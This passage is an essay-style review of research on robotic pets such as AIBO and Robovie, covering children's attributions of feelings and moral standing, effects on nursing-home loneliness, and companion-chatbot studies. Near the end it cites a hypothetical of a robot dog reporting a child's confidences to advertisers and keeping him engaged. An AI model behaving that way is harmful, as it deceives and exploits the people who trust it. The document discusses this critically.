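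But nearly all the younger children passed, even though the robot often failed to understand them. Shen's version of the test is somewhat generous, because it counts "it has feelings" as a moral reason even if the child doesn't mention harm. When only the traditional reasons count, the figures for the robot fall to 77% and 30%. The robot also announced its own injury, much as Robovie had protested. The sample came mostly from white, well-off families around Seattle.

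Some children said that Momo's feelings came from its programming and still mattered, a reason that fits neither pretence nor a mistake about living things. One 14-year-old said, "this code is making them feel sad, then they are still sad". About 10 of the younger children and 7 of the teenagers who met the robot reasoned this way, and nobody did so about the person, the pet or the basic phone.

Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, distinguishes several beliefs people might hold about a robot's mind. One is that the robot's mental states exist only within a story, which is close to Clark's view. Another is that something non-mental, such as a program, makes it true to say that the robot is sad. The 14-year-old seems to have held the second belief. Datteri points out that few researchers have set out to ask people which of these they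 believe.

Shen takes such reasoning as support for a new ontological category, but most of the participants' moral judgements fit categories they already had. The younger children judged the robot almost exactly as they judged a pet, with a significant difference on only one of five moral measures. The teenagers judged it like a basic phone, except that more of them thought it wrong to hit the robot. Hardly any of the participants thought it wrong to own and sell a pet, so a child who says that people can own a robot such as Robovie has not denied it moral standing.

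### Whether the belief fades

The decline with age recurs across the studies. Shen reports that the share of schoolchildren who affirmed AIBO's moral standing fell from 86% at ages 7 to 9 to 64% at ages 13 to 15. In Severson's dissertation, 42% of the 7-year-olds and 52% of the 10-year-olds passed the three-part test about hitting Pleo, but only 12% of the 26 adults did. By Severson and Carlson's own standard, this is evidence that the children were making a mistake that people grow out of, rather than using a new category.

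But not all the teenagers differed from younger children. In the Robovie study, 14 of the 30 fifteen-year-olds were in a group with moderate to low scores for the robot's mind, friendship and moral standing, compared with 11 of the 60 younger children. The other 16 mostly answered much as the younger children did. Severson suggested that children who grow up with robots might keep their beliefs as adults. Shen found no sign that experience with phones, computers or robots affected children's answers, though most of those devices were tools rather than companions.

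Adults do make some moral judgements about robots, at least about blame. In *Coding Manual for the Study*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues describe an experiment in which the robot Robovie wrongly denied each of 40 undergraduates a $20 prize. 65% of the students held it morally accountable to some degree, less than they would a person but more than they would a vending machine. This doesn't show that they thought the robot had moral standing.

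Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked about moral consideration more directly in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*. They had 975 American adults rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, partly on how wrong it would be to harm them. The participants gave a robot dog called Jennie the highest rating for moral standing of the AI systems, above a rock but below an ant. They had only seen a picture of Jennie and read two sentences about it, so their ratings are weak evidence of how adults would judge a robot dog they had lived with.

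## Whether robotic pets are good for children and others

Most of the children who met AIBO said it could be their friend, but this doesn't show that such a friendship would be good for them. People who argue about that mainly disagree about whether a robot replaces animals and people in someone's life or adds to them, and about whether habits formed with a robot carry over to people. Friedman and Kahn's studies measured neither. The evidence about older people is somewhat better. In a small trial in nursing homes, visits from AIBO reduced loneliness about as much as visits from a real dog.

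### Why Kahn and Friedman worried about children

In their 2004 report on the preschoolers, Kahn and colleagues accepted that children might form some kinds of moral relationship with robotic pets, but expected these relationships to be impoverished. They asked what it means to care about something that one knows is not alive. A person who has owned a car for decades can care about it and cry when it goes to the junkyard. The researchers called this caring derivative because it depends on the owner projecting life and personality onto the car. The owner may first have to learn what life and personality are by spending time with beings that can feel.

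Friedman and Kahn also pointed to what a child might miss with a robotic pet. Kahn told The Christian Science Monitor that children learn from a real animal's needs that their own desires don't always come first. In a University of Washington article, he pointed out that nobody has to feed AIBO and that it doesn't care about the child, even if it seems to. According to the 2004 report, time with a robot may hold back a young child's social and moral development if it partly replaces time with animals and people, and if the robot can do only part of what they do.

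The researchers called all this "our supposition", and their studies didn't test it. Nobody followed the preschoolers after their one session to see how they developed. Testing it would require comparing children who had lived with a robot for years to similar children who hadn't.

The point about derivative caring does not by itself show any harm. Children's care for dolls is derivative in the same way, and few people think that dolls stunt them. Derivative caring would matter if a child had too little contact with living beings to learn from, but then the problem would be the missing contact. So the argument depends mostly on whether the robot replaces that contact, which depends on what the child would otherwise be doing. A child loses contact with a living animal if the family buys a robot dog instead of a puppy, but not if the child plays with the robot instead of watching television.

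Another of the group's papers, *Social and moral relationships with robotic others?* (2004), calls people's relationship with robots psychologically impoverished, "maybe fundamentally". This is hard to reconcile with the conditional argument, which would weaken if robots could do more of what animals do. But the point about caring for something that isn't alive would still apply to a much better robot.

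### Company for older people

Friedman and Kahn were more hopeful about robotic pets for older people, many of whom can no longer look after an animal or live where pets are forbidden. On its project page, the University of Washington group suggested that a robot could give them some comfort and companionship, "yet not be harmed by incompetent care". A robot's lack of needs, which worried Friedman and Kahn in a child's pet, is an advantage here, presumably because older people have already learned to care for others.

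The philosopher Robert Sparrow rejected this hope in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002). He argued that a pet is real company because it experiences things along with its owner, while a robot experiences nothing, so an owner who loves a robot as they would a pet must believe, at least unconsciously, that it loves them back. Sparrow thinks people have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately, and that they fail in it when they devote time and energy to a worthless relationship. He also thinks manufacturers act unethically if they intend people to make this mistake or can foresee that they will.

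He compares robotic pets to a virtual reality machine that convinces bedridden grandparents they are going to dances and skiing. He says few people would accept this as an answer to the grandparents' loneliness, even if the grandparents agreed to it. But he has no objection to a robot dog as entertainment, and likens it to a television. He also grants that his argument would not apply to a robot with a real personality.

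The weakest step in Sparrow's argument is the claim that affection for a robot pet requires a false belief. If Clark is right that people treat social robots as depictions, an owner can be fond of the dog that AIBO depicts without being wrong about the machine. Sparrow has another objection that doesn't depend on deception. Older people are lonely partly because families have moved apart and because of how society treats the old. Changing that would be expensive, and he feared that robots would become an excuse not to try.

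Sherry Turkle, a psychologist and historian of science, worries about authenticity, or whether anyone is there to return a person's affection. Donath (2018), in *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?*, reports that one of Turkle's deepest concerns is how easy relationships with robots are. A robot dog never soils the carpet, and many AIBO owners liked being able to switch theirs off when they went on holiday. People who get used to this may lose patience with companions who have needs. Turkle is more concerned with "what loving will come to mean" than with whether children will love robots more than animals.

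Banks, Willoughby and Banks (2008), in *Animal-assisted therapy and loneliness in nursing homes*, compared loneliness among residents visited by a dog called Sparky, residents visited by AIBO, and residents visited by neither. Both visited groups became less lonely than the third, and Medical Xpress' *Faux Fido eases loneliness in nursing home residents* (2008) reports no statistical difference between the effects of the real dog and the robot.

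Accounts of the trial's design differ. dvm360's *Robot or real* (2008) reports 38 residents and half an hour a day, while a systematic review, *What are the effects of animals on the health and wellbeing*, reports 42 residents and half an hour a week for eight weeks. Perhaps 42 people started and 38 finished. The review classes the trial as non-randomised, so the groups may have differed from the start. With about 13 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two dogs.

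The residents also filled in a questionnaire about their attachment to their visitor. Those who met AIBO scored as high on general attachment as those who met Sparky, but lower on the questions about animal rights and welfare. Similarly, many owners on the AIBO forums wrote about companionship and few about moral standing. Attachment did not explain the fall in loneliness, because the residents who were more attached were not the ones whose loneliness fell most.

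Sparrow expected any large benefit to come from a delusion about the robot's affection, but the trial gives no evidence that it did. Supporters of robotic pets can't attribute the benefit to a bond with the robot either, because somebody presumably had to bring each dog to the resident's room, and a break in the routine or something new to talk about might have helped by itself. Sparrow himself lists conversation between people among the few benefits that a robotic pet could plausibly provide. A fourth group, with a human visitor and no dog, would have helped to settle this.

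Later reviews are cautiously favourable. *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents* combined this trial with one of Paro, a robotic seal, both of which had found a significant drop in loneliness. The combined estimate was a drop of about half a standard deviation, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of 1.24 to a rise of 0.22, so there may be no effect. Another review, *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia*, found only one study that had measured loneliness with a scale. In that study, older adults without dementia were less lonely after one month with a robotic pet and remained so after two, which suggests that the benefit outlasts the initial novelty.

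Sparrow already accepted that an imitation might make people feel better, but he denies that feeling better in this way is worth much, so none of these results would change his mind on the main point. Residents who know that AIBO is a robot and still want it to come back would probably disagree with him, and it is hard to see why their judgement should count for less than his.

### A robot that obeys and a robot that objects

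The group returned to the subject of children in its 2012 paper on Robovie, the humanoid robot that protested when an experimenter sent it into a closet. Kahn and colleagues imagine an 8-year-old boy who spends every afternoon with a robot and considers it one of his best friends. If the robot brings him water, plays cards and changes games whenever he says so, he may get used to being the master of a servant. He would also miss out on the arguments and compromises with other children that several theories of moral development treat as essential.

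A designer could instead make the robot refuse some orders and complain about bad treatment, as Robovie did. But then it would be claiming feelings and moral standing that the authors think robots do not have and arguably never can. They consider both designs problematic and admit that they have "no easy answer".

A middle way may be possible, because a robot can refuse without claiming to suffer. It could stop playing when a child hits it, or wait until the child has let someone else take a turn. A video game that ends when the player breaks a rule does much the same, and people don't think it is pretending to be hurt. Some children would probably still believe the robot had feelings, as many did with AIBO.

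AIBO had some of the drawbacks of both designs. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 2004 that the ERS-7, a later model, appeared hurt when someone hit it on the nose, and learned not to repeat certain behaviour. So it displayed an emotion it didn't have and taught its owner that hitting works.

### Whether habits carry over to people

The case against the obedient robot rests on the assumption that children who mistreat robots will become more likely to mistreat people. Kahn and colleagues did not test this. They wrote that the absence of any such effect would be "a lot to hope for", and pointed to research on violent television and video games, citing a 2006 study of people with long exposure to violent games. It is hard to tell from such a study whether the games made players less sensitive to violence or less sensitive people chose the games. Violent games also reward players for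 violence, so even a clear effect of playing them would not show that ordering a robot about has a similar effect.

The preschool study gives some reason to doubt that being rough with animal-shaped toys makes children cruel, because the children mistreated the stuffed dog far more often than AIBO. If it did, plush toys would be the greater danger, and children have thrown them about for generations. But a plush toy doesn't react, so hitting one is plausibly less like practising cruelty than hitting a robot. Testing this would require an experiment that compares how children treat other people after playing with each kind of toy.

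James Hughes, a sociologist whom The Christian Science Monitor also interviewed, feared that treating a robotic animal as a lesser being could "bleed over" to certain humans. His example was a person in a vegetative state, who may have no more self-awareness than AIBO. He asked why that patient deserves respect if AIBO deserves none because it lacks self-awareness. This question challenges people's reasons but shows little about their habits. Someone can answer that the patient, unlike AIBO, had a life and wishes of their own, and that answer holds however people treat AIBO.

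In the same article, Peter Danielson, who directed a centre for applied ethics at the University of British Columbia, saw more danger in valuing such machines too highly. He thought that putting a robotic kitten in a microwave would be foolish but not morally forbidden, and he objected to treating a kitten-shaped piece of plastic better than a pig, which is sentient and intelligent. He argued that a child who understands technology will find such a rule stupid, and that adults who insist on it will lose their moral authority. Danielson was predicting that one bad rule would lead children to distrust better ones, and he offered no more evidence for this than Kahn and colleagues did for their own prediction about carry-over.

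Donath considers the possibility that kindness to artificial pets carries over to others. She suggests that practicing compassion increases it rather than using it up. Her example is a child at a family gathering who is busy with a Tamagotchi, a key-chain toy that "dies" if its owner neglects it. One parent might tell the child to put the toy away and pay attention to Grandmother, while another might see it as practice in looking after someone. Both could be right, since the toy might teach care in general while taking attention away from Grandmother.

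Hopes for robots as therapy also depend on whether the benefits carry over beyond time with the robot. In *Robotic animals might aid in the social development of children with autism* (2008), Stanton, Kahn and colleagues studied 11 children with autism, aged 5 to 8. In a single session, each child spent time with AIBO and with Kasha, a mechanical toy dog that could not detect or respond to anything around it. The children spoke more words to AIBO than to Kasha. With AIBO, they also showed more of three kinds of behaviour typical of children without autism, which the researchers coded as verbal engagement, reciprocal interaction and authentic interaction.

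The children seemed to interact more with AIBO overall and to show fewer autistic behaviours with it, but these differences were not statistically significant (p-values from .07 to .09). Kasha was a better comparison than the stuffed dog in the preschool study because, like AIBO, it was mechanical. But the experiment shows only that AIBO drew more social behaviour from a few children while they were with it. To work as therapy, it would have to change how they behave with people afterwards, which the researchers did not measure. Anyone who expects this benefit to carry over to people also needs a reason to think that rough treatment of the robot would not.

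### Whether a robot replaces other company

The animal rights group PETA welcomed robotic pets because they might replace real ones. Its spokeswoman Lisa Lange told The Christian Science Monitor that people who choose a robot recognise that they "aren't up to the commitment" of caring for an animal. Kahn could agree that dogs are better off when such people buy a robot and still think that their children lose something. There is less reason for either PETA's approval or Kahn's concern if most buyers would never have had a dog, or go on to get one as well.

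Young adults who lived with a small robot for a week mostly added it to their social lives. Li and Xu (2026), in *Reflecting, Evoking, and Reshaping Connection*, lent 20 students aged 18 to 25 Eilik, a desk robot about five inches tall that has a screen for a face and reacts to touch. The students kept diaries and gave interviews at the end. Most became less interested as Eilik's reactions grew predictable, and a few forgot it was there. But many showed it to friends or family. One student took it to a community dinner, where people came over to meet it, and another enjoyed it again after seeing others react to it.

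However, some of the students' remarks support Turkle. One liked not having to make herself "presentable" for Eilik, and others valued being able to vent at it without consequences. Another said that it "will not teach me how to communicate my wants and needs", which is close to Kahn's worry about children. The study was short, and Eilik is not a pet. The students also already had friends to show it to, and a lonely person might use it quite differently.

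Interest does not always fade so fast. Zhao Zhao and colleagues went back to families who had received a robot in 2021 to help their children learn to read. According to Scimex's *When retired robots become part of the family*, some still wanted it four years later as a keepsake, pet or companion, and one child called it "my little brother". This shows that a child's attachment to a robot can last for years, but not that the robot replaced anyone.

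The larger studies are of chatbots, and their results differ. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. After three weeks, they found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. Hedrih (2026), summarising that study in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and that doing so may have made them lonelier over time.

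Both results could be right. Ten minutes a day for three weeks is a small dose, and people who choose a chatbot for company may use it very differently from people who are given one in a study. The randomised study is better evidence about cause, but the year-long study is closer to the situation that worries critics. The year-long result also fits Sparrow's more recent argument, in Monash University's *AI imaginary friends no substitute for human connection*, that digital companions for older people could deepen their isolation.

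These chatbot studies are a better guide to AI toys that talk than to robot dogs, because AIBO could not hold a conversation. All the participants were adults, so the studies are a poor guide to children in either case. According to ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026), researchers who study teenagers have called for work that follows them over time and suggested that designers could build AI that steers adolescents towards other people.

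Whether companies will do so depends partly on how they make their money, which is Donath's main concern. She calls AIBO "innocent", because its makers wanted owners only to like it and play with it. Sony sold the robot outright, and made no profit on it because it was so expensive to build. Donath expects that advertising could pay for cheaper successors. A boy might then confide in a robot dog that reports what he says to an advertising network and recommends things for him to buy. A company that earned money this way would also want him to spend more time with the robot, which would probably leave him less time with friends.
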